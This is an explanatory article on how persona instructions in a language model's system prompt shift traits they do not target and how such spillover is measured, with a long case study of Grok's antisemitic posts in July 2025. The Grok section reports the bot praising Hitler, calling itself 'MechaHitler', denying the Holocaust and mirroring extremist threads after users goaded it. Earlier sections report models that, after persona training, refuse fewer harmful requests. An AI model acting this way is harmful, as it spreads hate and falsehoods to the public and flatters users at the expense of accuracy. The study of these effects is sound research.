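# How a persona instruction changes a language model's other traits, and how the change is measured

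## Persona instructions, traits and what counts as spillover

Companies that build products on a large language model often want it to write in a certain character, such as a formal assistant for a bank or one that teases players for a games company. The easiest way to do this is to describe the character in words. A *persona instruction* is text that tells a model what character or tone to adopt, and its *target trait* is the disposition its author wants to change, such as bluntness. *Spillover* is a change in any other disposition, relative to a control prompt. For example, a model told to be blunt may also refuse fewer requests or start insulting people. The best-known public example of spillover came from xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025.

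### Instruction, training and steering

A persona instruction usually sits in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's messages. Anthropic's guide for developers using Claude, *Prompting best practices*, recommends setting a role there to focus behaviour and tone, and says that even one sentence makes a difference. Its example is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the company's own rules, the developer's instructions and the user's requests.

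Persona instructions leave more unspecified than most other instructions do. The sample system prompt in Anthropic's *System prompts*, an older page, is "Respond only in Spanish", and anyone can check whether a reply complies. "Be blunt" doesn't set a property that can be checked this way, and it doesn't specify how a blunt character should respond to a frightened user or a racist joke. The model presumably fills in those responses from its training, and spillover can occur when it does.

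Developers can also train a model to use a tone without any instruction, by adjusting its weights, which are the numbers set during training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample replies written in the wanted character. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies and a scoring rule rewards the ones that fit. *Steering* adds a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing the prompt or the weights. A *persona vector* is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared the same 25 personas under a system prompt, worked examples in the prompt, and steering.

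The side effects of changing a trait depend partly on the method used, so a system prompt gives a rough forecast of what training would do. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) changed 24 traits one at a time in models from two families, using system prompts, sets of eight examples, supervised fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning. They compared how the methods ranked side effects, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.58 between system prompts and supervised fine-tuning, and 0.42 between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

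### Traits, items and the measurement model

Most of this research uses traits from human personality psychology. The *Big Five* are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). A rival scheme, HEXACO, has six dimensions, including honesty-humility. The *Dark Triad* consists of narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). A model's *behavioural profile* is its set of scores on many dispositions.

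A single cue can raise some traits and lower others. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned an invented word in training. With that word in the system prompt, all three Dark Triad scores rose to near the top of the scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness barely changed. Averaging the Big Five scores would have hidden most of these changes.

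Personality tests consist of *items*, each a single statement or question. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave models two Big Five tests, one with 300 items and one with 44. A typical item is "I am the life of the party", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item, such as "I keep in the background" for extraversion, indicates less of the trait. The scorer subtracts the answers to reverse-keyed items from 6, then averages the scores of all the items for the trait.

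Behind the averaging stands a simple model of where an answer comes from:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The trait is a *factor*, a variable that researchers infer from items that vary together. An item's *intercept* is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait level is average (zero), and its *loading* is how strongly the item reflects the trait. If an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, a respondent one unit above average should answer about 3.8. On a reverse-keyed item with the same intercept and a loading of −0.8, that respondent should answer about 2.2, which becomes 3.8 after reverse-scoring.

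The equation also shows why test scores can be misleading under a persona. When an instruction changes a model's answers, the trait, the intercept or the loading may have changed. A difference in scores equals a difference in the trait only if intercepts and loadings stay the same under both prompts, a condition that psychometricians call measurement invariance. For example, if a persona only makes a model agree more, by half a point on every item, scores rise by 0.5 on forward-keyed items and fall by 0.5 on reverse-keyed items after their scores are flipped. These shifts cancel in a test with equal numbers of each, but few tests are exactly balanced. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) used a neuroticism scale with 33 forward-keyed items and 27 reverse-keyed ones, so a tenth of the shift would remain in the average score.

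Scores can also come from graded answers instead of ratings. Hunter's team asked models open questions and had another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait.

### The spillover table

Put personas in the rows of a table and traits in the columns. Each cell then holds one subtraction:

spillover of persona P on trait T = score on T under P − score on T under the control prompt

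In the target trait's column, the same subtraction gives the intended effect. Hunter and colleagues define spillover by this subtraction, but they rescale the grades. They convert them to log-odds, so that a move from 95 to 99 counts for more than a move from 50 to 54, and divide by each trait's standard deviation to make the columns comparable. Across all their methods, the typical change in an off-target trait was about a quarter of the change in the target trait, and stronger attempts to change the target trait caused larger side effects.

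A row means little if the instruction hardly changed the target trait. Hunter's team dropped 24 of 240 runs for this reason. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) divide each off-target change by the change in the target trait, so that strong and weak instructions can be compared. They had to leave out one condition, in which a small Llama model was told to be highly conscientious, because its conscientiousness score rose by only 0.008 standard deviations and dividing by such a small number gives a meaningless result.

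The wording of the instruction also determines which changes count as spillover. Feng's prompt for low agreeableness describes the model as holding grudges, criticising others' shortcomings, defending its views stubbornly and angering easily, so a model that becomes angrier under that prompt is following the instruction. Hunter's team have a similar problem with traits that overlap in meaning, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, and they acknowledge that their spillover figures include both expected and surprising links.

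Without a control, a model's defaults can be mistaken for effects of the persona. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) use "spillover" for the unintended traits that accompany an assigned persona, and they measure how consistently a model expresses them. Their score runs from 0 (the same label every time) to 1 (an even split). Llama-3.3 70B, given only an occupation, scored 0.05 on happiness, so it expressed nearly the same mood each time it was given the same occupation. They attribute such consistency to stereotypes and to model defaults. The score cannot separate the two, because a model that sounds cheerful whatever its occupation would also score near 0, even though the occupation had no effect.

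The obvious control is a prompt with no persona in it. Feng's team use one, and *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares its Big Five scores with an "Unspecified" condition. However, a single neutral prompt is an unreliable baseline because rewording it also changes the scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) gave models the same test in three equivalent wordings and got very different scores on almost every trait. According to the review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), personality profiles also change when the answer options are labelled with letters instead of numbers, or when the scale runs in reverse order.

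Newer models' test scores also depend on how the prompt is worded, to varying degrees. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) reworded their neutral test prompt for nine models while keeping its meaning and answer options. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while other models' scores changed more. The team ran the two versions about two months apart, so model updates may explain some of the difference.

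A better baseline is a set of neutral prompts. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested seven models with 162 personas, with 30 wordings of "helpful assistant", and with no persona. The spread among the 30 wordings measures the effect of phrasing alone. Personas produced a wider spread in every evaluation. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas differed by 38.56 percentage points in accuracy. They mostly measured accuracy, bias and attitudes, but the design suits personality scores equally well. A cell in the spillover table deserves attention when the change it reports is larger than the spread among neutral wordings.

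For a trained persona, the matching control is a model trained on neutral data. Hunter's team trained such models and found that their traits shifted too. Across many different target traits, the team's Qwen3.5-9B model tended to claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user. They call this *drift*. Predicting the side effects of supervised fine-tuning from each trait's average shift across all target traits scored 0.58, equally accurate as predicting them from the system-prompt results.

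### Covariance across people, models and personas

*Trait covariance* is the pattern in which scores on different traits rise and fall together. It depends on what each data point represents. In covariance across people, each point is a human respondent. In covariance across models, each point is a different model under one neutral prompt. In covariance across personas, each point is the same model under a different persona, so one model can supply a whole sample. For example, Serapio-García's team combined 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with varied test instructions to get 1,250 response profiles from each model.

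An invented example shows why the people and the other models cannot stand in for the personas. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 on bluntness, and 4, 3 and 2 on warmth. Three models, A, B and C, happen to produce the same three pairs of scores under a control prompt. In both groups the blunter respondent is the colder one, and the correlation is −1. Now give model A some personas. Here are two ways the results could come out:

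| Prompt given to model A | Bluntness | Warmth, outcome 1 | Warmth, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "Be playful" | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| "Be blunt" | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In outcome 1, the blunt persona lowers warmth by two points, and the correlation across personas is −1. In outcome 2, the persona raises warmth by one point, and the correlation is +1. Outcome 2 could arise if model A's developer had trained it to add reassurance to hard messages. Both outcomes are consistent with the data on people and on models A, B and C, because none of those data include model A under a persona.

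Real measurements diverge in much the same way. Feng's team compared the relations between HEXACO traits in 25,914 people with the off-target changes in three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They scored the match from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction), with 0 meaning no relation. When the persona lowered a trait, the match was about 0.55 in every model. When the persona raised a trait, the match was roughly zero in DeepSeek, −0.11 in Llama and −0.29 in GPT-4o-mini. The human data give one slope for each pair of traits, whether a trait is raised or lowered, but a single slope did not describe these models' changes in both directions.

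Hunter's team found that correlations between traits in humans only weakly predict the traits of trained personas too (0.32). Training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more likely to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what the human data predict.

Covariance across models is limited in a different way, because it reflects whatever distinguishes one company's product from another's, or one version from the next. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. That dimension partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about having feelings and bodily sensations. We can't tell from this result how one of those models would respond to being told to be blunt. Spillover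 tables from other models are much more useful for predicting that. In Hunter's experiments, the tables of two quite different models under system prompts agreed at 0.83.

The side effects of asking a model to be blunt are a matter of how traits covary across personas within that model. Strictly, they are given by one row of that model's table, the row for the blunt prompt. Even a correlation across personas can't show that spillover is stronger in one direction than the other, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Hunter's team found that training models to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59 on their standardised scale, while training them to be narcissistic moved honesty and humility by only 0.08.

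## Grok in July 2025: an instruction to offend and what followed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on Musk's social network X. Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies in public. In July 2025 those replies turned antisemitic within days of a change to the system prompt. Outsiders could see the change because xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts in May, after the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, reports that xAI blamed the May episode on someone who made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt.

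### From the July 4 weekend to the apology

Musk had complained for weeks about Grok's politics. When Grok wrote in June that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence, he said it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4 he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

That weekend xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them well. The NPR story *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) dates the edit to Sunday, July 6, while *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates it to that Monday.

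Users first noticed that Grok's answers had moved to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported on the morning of July 8 that Grok had told someone that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". Grok cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", the foundation's plan for government. It's debatable whether this counts as spillover, because an instruction to distrust the media and make politically incorrect claims more or less calls for such answers.

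Grok's posts on July 8 went much further. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied with remarks about Jewish surnames and the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. Futurism's *Grok mocks developers racist posts* also reports racist claims about Black people. The published prompt contained no instructions to produce any of this content.

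xAI switched the bot off that afternoon and deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt the same day. On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI released its next model, Grok 4, that day as well. Late on Friday, July 11, the company apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

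### The words xAI blamed

In its apology, xAI blamed different words from the ones reporters had found in the published prompt. It said that a code update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally appended retired instructions to @grok's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 PM the next day. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the full statement, lists eleven of them. Some are routine, such as leaving out links and replying in the language of the post. One describes Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for unapologetically frank), and another warns against blindly deferring to mainstream authority or media. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a similar warning in a prompt from two months earlier, which is consistent with xAI's description of the instructions as old code.

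xAI then ran *ablations*, tests in which engineers take out part of a system and see what changes. It named three lines as the culprits:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating what the post already contains.

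The published line isn't among the three. Willison (2025) notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of the three, now retired, appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The two lines are easy to confuse because both mention political correctness. The published line permits a kind of claim if the evidence supports it. The retired line is much more of a persona instruction, because it describes a character who doesn't mind offending a particular group of people and sets no condition.

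xAI also explained how the three lines did their damage. They led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, including hate speech. The tone instruction in particular made it put earlier posts in the thread ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. Musk's "too compliant" is a short version of the same story.

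If this is right, a good part of the episode was sycophancy, meaning agreement with users at the expense of accuracy. Two of the three lines have nothing to do with giving offence. In an antisemitic thread they produce an antisemitic reply, and in a gardening thread they would presumably have produced a chatty reply about gardening.

Engadget reports that Grok made Nazi references without any prompting in some cases, which suggests that user requests alone can't account for all of the posts. xAI's explanation could still hold, since Grok could also pick up material from elsewhere on X, and its own earlier replies became part of the threads it was reading.

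### What removing a line can show

xAI published no figures from its ablations. Outsiders don't know how many replies the engineers generated, how they scored them, or how far the bad replies fell when each line was gone. The company did report one useful check. After deleting the whole appended set, it reran the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies and confirmed that the problem had gone. If xAI described this accurately, it's good evidence that the set mattered.

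It's weaker evidence about any single line. Removing a line shows what it contributes when everything else stays in place, which can be very different from what it does alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers run the same threads under four prompts and count the share of replies with antisemitic content:

| | Without the tone and engagement lines | With the tone and engagement lines |
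|---|---|---|
| Without the "not afraid to offend" line | 1% | 3% |
| With the "not afraid to offend" line | 2% | 20% |

The full prompt gives a harm rate of 20%. Removing the "offend" line cuts the rate to 3%, and removing the other two lines cuts it to 2%, so all three would appear responsible in an ablation. Without the other two lines, adding the "offend" line raises the rate only from 1% to 2%. Most of the harm comes from the combination, which accounts for 16 points (20 − 2 − 3 + 1). The spillover from the "offend" line is therefore 1 point or 17 points, depending on what else is in the prompt.

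A proper test of the persona line would fill in this table with real data. The testers would keep the model version, threads, search results and rest of the prompt the same, and run each thread many times, because the same prompt can produce different replies. They would also need a version of the prompt with a harmless sentence in place of the "offend" line, since any rewording can change a model's answers. Graders shouldn't know which prompt produced which reply.

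The threads should include many ordinary ones. If the line makes Grok hostile even in a conversation about gardening, it has changed the bot's disposition. If Grok becomes hostile only under extremist posts, the line has mostly made it a better mimic, and the developer would need a different fix.

Researchers have already made single-change comparisons of this kind with a real Grok prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compared the published Grok 4 prompt with a copy edited for the study to favour a conservative Christian worldview. xAI is best placed to run the test for the July incident, because outsiders now have the wording but not the exact system that was running on July 8, and many of the original posts are gone.

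### Other explanations

The public mostly saw Grok's most shocking replies, because those were the ones people shared, and some people had worked hard to get them. The blogger thezvi concedes in *No, Grok, No* that the examples in such posts are cherry-picked and somewhat engineered, but considers that a fair standard for a bot that its owner promotes as a source of truth. That may be a reasonable way to judge xAI, but the selection is a serious problem for measuring spillover. Nobody outside the company knows how many ordinary replies Grok posted on the same day, so the rate of offensive replies can't be calculated and compared with a normal day's.

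Grok's normal rate of offensive posts wasn't zero, either. In mid-May, well before both July changes, it wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust, as Czopek recounts.

The model itself may have changed too. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up*, Read argues that editing a prompt isn't usually enough to transform a chatbot's whole personality, and that new training data probably played a part. Some of that data may have come from X users, whom Musk had asked on June 21 to post "divisive facts" for Grok's training. Their replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Read also reports a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, that xAI may have been running Grok 4 on X before announcing it. The theory is based on a reply about Jeffrey Epstein that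 Grok wrote in the first person, as if it were Musk.

All of this is weak evidence. xAI says the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", and Read's premise is too strong, because experiments by Hunter's team found that system prompts alone can shift many traits at once. A cue to be offensive may also lead the model to adopt a broader hostile character that it learned in training, in which case the prompt and the training data would both have contributed. Still, a new model or new training data would explain the timing about as well as the prompt does, and only xAI has the records that could rule them out.

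The dates weakly support xAI's account. Until 11 PM on July 7, Grok had the published line but not the retired ones, and for most of July 8 it had both. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, from the morning of July 8, describes right-leaning answers but doesn't mention praise of Hitler. However, nobody was sampling Grok's posts systematically, so milder antisemitic replies could have appeared earlier without making the news.

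### The "politically incorrect" line in later prompts

The published line does not seem to have been enough on its own to cause the outbreak, which did not recur when the line reappeared in Grok 4's system prompt. Willison shared a copy of that prompt on GitHub on July 11 (simonw, 2025), and it contains the "politically incorrect" sentence word for word. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts but left it in place for the new model.

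Grok 4 had two problems, both unlike the stream of antisemitic replies on July 8. It told some users who asked that its surname was "MechaHitler", which xAI attributed to web searches that turned up the meme. It also often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration.

This comparison is imperfect because Grok 4 is a different model and many of its users talk to it in private, without a thread of other people's posts. A closer one comes from @grok itself. In *Who Controls the Conversation*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected dated edits to its prompt. (They also attribute the July incident to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May incident.) On July 12, the day after the apology, xAI again allowed the bot to be politically incorrect if its response was well substantiated. So a very similar instruction went back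 into the same bot, on the same platform, within four days of the July incident.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI then removed the permission. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* says that on July 15 xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that the sentence was still in Grok 4's prompt around then. xAI publishes separate prompt files for separate products, so these reports may describe different files.

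Grok produced Holocaust denial again in November 2025, when it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. The JC's *France investigating Grok Holocaust denial* (2025) notes that Grok was replying under a post about a French neo-Nazi, and PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* reports that it later retracted the claim. This was a grave falsehood, but it was a single widely shared reply, far more limited than the events of July 8. As in July, the bot was replying under extremist material.

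All this makes it unlikely that the "politically incorrect" line was sufficient on its own, but it doesn't show that the line is harmless, because xAI had added other protections by the time the line returned. On July 8 xAI announced a measure to block hate speech before Grok posts, which could hide bad replies without making the model less likely to write them. The new prompt also let Grok ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The return of the published line is not evidence about the effect of the retired "not afraid to offend" line, which is the one xAI blamed.

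### Later audits of Grok's politics

The closest thing to a controlled test of Grok's prompts is a New York Times test of its politics. Reporters used xAI's developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They applied system prompts that xAI had used at different times, so they could compare the prompts without relying on screenshots. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the data pointed to the left.

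According to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by July 11 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Much of the movement would have cancelled out in a single left-right score. The Decoder reports that a version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

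This is decent evidence that the prompts changed the politics of Grok's answers. But each prompt differed from the last in several lines, so the test can't isolate the effect of "politically incorrect". It also measured opinions on policy, which don't reliably predict whether a bot will praise Hitler in a hostile thread.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the same scripted conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July 2026. The scripted user revealed a political identity over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Another company's model scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

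Grok 3's answers tended to match the user's politics. On a scale where 5 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal, they averaged 9.24 for strongly liberal users and 1.90 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still leaned conservative with conservative users, averaging 3.58 for moderates and 0.83 for strong conservatives, but it no longer leaned liberal with strong liberals, for whom it averaged 4.41. Both models refused to take a position most of the time, so each of these averages rests on only 20 to 50 answers. Counting every refusal as a neutral 5 almost hides the change, giving overall averages of 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

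Timoneda also tested Grok 4.3 on Nazism, which it condemned to every scripted user, including one who expressed mild sympathy for the Nazi period. These were private conversations through the developer interface, with no thread of other people's posts and no instruction to match their tone, so the result is weak evidence of how @grok would behave on X.

Timoneda points out that the comparison shows that Grok's behaviour changed between the two releases, but not why. The shift matches Musk's stated aims, but it could also be a side effect of training decisions that had nothing to do with abortion. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what training data and scoring rules xAI used for each model, and whether any hidden instructions were in force. They also cannot run further tests on the older model, because xAI no longer offers access to Grok 3. Even a complete archive of the published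 prompts would not have helped explain the July incident, because the instructions that xAI blamed were never among them.

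## Whether a human personality test measures a prompted model

A human personality questionnaire could be a convenient way to fill in a spillover table, because it takes little effort to run and scores five traits at once, including those a developer didn't mean to change. Researchers disagree about whether the scores mean the same thing for a language model as for a person. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind or the University of Cambridge, found that some models' scores are reliable and valid under particular prompts. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that the models' answers lack the structure the tests rely on, and concluded that the scores can't be read as personality.

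### The evidence that the tests work

Psychologists validate a test on people who differ from one another. A model with a fixed prompt tends to give the same answers each time, so Serapio-García's team varied the prompt to create differences they could analyse. Each of their 1,250 simulated respondents combined one of the 50 short self-descriptions with one of five ways of introducing each statement (such as "Thinking about the statement" or "Regarding the statement") and one of five ways of presenting the answer scale. Every item went into a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The revised preprint covers 18 models. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

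Each simulated respondent took the 300-item Big Five test, the 44-item one, and eleven short scales on matters that go with personality in people. Two of the eleven covered positive and negative emotion, four covered aggression, three covered values such as achievement, and two covered creativity. The team then checked four properties:

- *Reliability* is consistency among the items for one trait. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, rises when the items correlate, and 0.70 is a common minimum. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the two best models, scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on every trait. PaLM 62B, which had no training in following instructions, scored between −0.55 and 0.67.
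- *Convergent validity* means that two tests of the same trait agree. The long and short tests correlated at 0.90 on average in both of the best models.
- *Discriminant validity* means that a test correlates less with tests of other traits. The team wanted a gap of at least 0.40. Flan-PaLM 540B had a gap of 0.51 and GPT-4o had 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo managed only 0.28.
- *Criterion validity* means that scores relate to outside measures as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity.

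These are good numbers by human standards. But even in the best models, scores on different traits correlated at about 0.4 on average, so a self-description that moved one score tended to move others. All eleven outside measures were also questionnaires, which the same model answered in the same format while playing the same characters, so some of the agreement may come from a shared way of answering. The team acknowledges this risk, and also compared the scores with social media posts that the models wrote.

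The second half of the study comes closer to a persona instruction. The team added trait adjectives from a list of 104 to the self-descriptions. For high extraversion, the prompt described the character as "extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". Modifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" gave each trait nine levels. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the full range of possible scores. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores moved by only 0.78 points on average.

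This shows that the scores respond to instructions, but it's a fairly easy test of validity because the team matched its adjectives to the facets that the 300-item test measures. A model could do well by recognising that a talkative character would agree with statements about talking.

The team reported that traits the prompt didn't mention stayed "relatively stable". In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, median openness stayed near 3 whichever other trait the prompt targeted. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved the most, though less than when the prompt targeted them. The team judged this from plots of the scores and gave summary figures only for the targeted traits, so it is hard to tell how much the other traits changed.

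Flan-PaLM 540B wrote posts with conservative political views when the prompt asked for very low openness. These views were probably part of the instruction rather than a side effect, because the team's adjectives for low openness include "socially conservative". The team, however, suggests that biased training data may link low openness to conservative views.

### The evidence that they don't

Sühr's team first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five test with no persona, and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. For each respondent, they flipped the scores on reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of those flipped scores from the average on forward-keyed items. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, while someone who answers 4 to everything gets 2, because the flipped 4s become 2s.

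People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which means they often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's result was less unusual, since about one person in nine scored higher. With a bias this large, a model's extraversion score depends heavily on how many reverse-keyed items the test contains.

In the second experiment, the team gave each model 100 personas, written as short self-descriptions, and a 60-item personality test, the BFI-2. They then looked for the five human personality factors in the answers.

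One way to check whether the Big Five describe a model's answers is *exploratory factor analysis*. It finds a small number of factors that account for the correlations between items, without assuming which items belong together, and estimates how strongly each item loads on each factor. If the Big Five describe the answers, the items for each trait should load strongly on one factor and only weakly on the other four, and reverse-keyed items should load with the opposite sign. Sühr's team used principal component analysis, a closely related method. The items formed five clear groups in the human answers, but not in any model's answers under any of the prompts. GPT-4's answers partly separated forward-keyed items from reverse-keyed ones, and the other two models' answers mostly didn't.

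In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the researcher specifies the pattern in advance, for example that an item about talkativeness loads on extraversion and nothing else. The pattern implies particular correlations. Two extraversion items with standardised loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The software chooses the loadings that come closest to the observed correlations, and *fit indices* summarise how far off the result still is:

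- The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 minus the model's misfit divided by the misfit of a model in which no items correlate at all. A perfect model scores 1, and the usual standard is at least 0.95. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalises complicated models more.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity and the number of respondents. A perfect model scores 0, and the usual standard is 0.06 or less.
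- The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and the ones the model implies, so lower is better here too.

These were the results when each item had its own prompt:

| | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, five-factor model | RMSEA, five-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
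| People | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Usual standard | at least 0.70 | at least 0.95 | at most 0.06 |

The reliability figures look good for every model, but the fit is poor for all of them. The human fit figures need some caution because they come from a different Big Five test, and they also miss the usual standard. People rarely answer so neatly that each item reflects just one trait, so it is fairer to compare the models with people than with that standard. GPT-4's fit is moderately worse than people's, and the other two models' fit is much worse.

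### Why consistent answers aren't enough

Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of items and their average correlation, so it doesn't test whether the items reflect a single trait. Suppose a 12-item scale consists of two groups of six, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and 0 between them. Its alpha is 0.85, the same as Llama 2's in the table, even though the total score mixes two unrelated quantities. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that researchers shouldn't interpret alpha until the factor model fits.

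The role of test length also removes part of the conflict between the two studies. The 60-item test has 12 items per trait and the 300-item test has 60. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts the reliability of a test that is *n* times as long:

new reliability = *n* × old reliability / (1 + (*n* − 1) × old reliability)

GPT-3.5's alpha was 0.70 on the shorter test, so a test five times as long should have an alpha of 3.5 / 3.8 = 0.92. Serapio-García's team got an average of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 300-item test. The teams may have used different releases of the model, but test length can account for nearly all of the gap. Sühr's team suggested two explanations, test length and the possibility that Google's PaLM models are better at simulating people. The second can't explain why a GPT model also scored so well.

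Serapio-García's team also ran an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution", and got results close to Sühr's. Just over 72% of the items loaded on the intended factor in the two best models, but fewer than 45% did in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The team points out that scores computed from these factors correlated well with the ordinary averages, at 0.73 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.71 for GPT-4o when averaged over the five traits. But the correlation was only 0.38 for Flan-PaLM's neuroticism and 0.41 for GPT-4o's extraversion, so for some traits the ordinary score and the factor score differ considerably.

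A later study co-authored by Serapio-García produced results closer to the critics' view. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas based on either one of 150 short self-descriptions or the demographic profile (age, sex, occupation, income and so on) of one of 1,000 real people from a BBC survey. With the self-descriptions, GPT-4's results looked fairly good, although its traits correlated much more strongly with each other than people's do. With the demographic profiles, only three or four of the 13 scales reached an alpha of 0.70 in either model. The team concluded that neither model's answers recovered the expected five factors.

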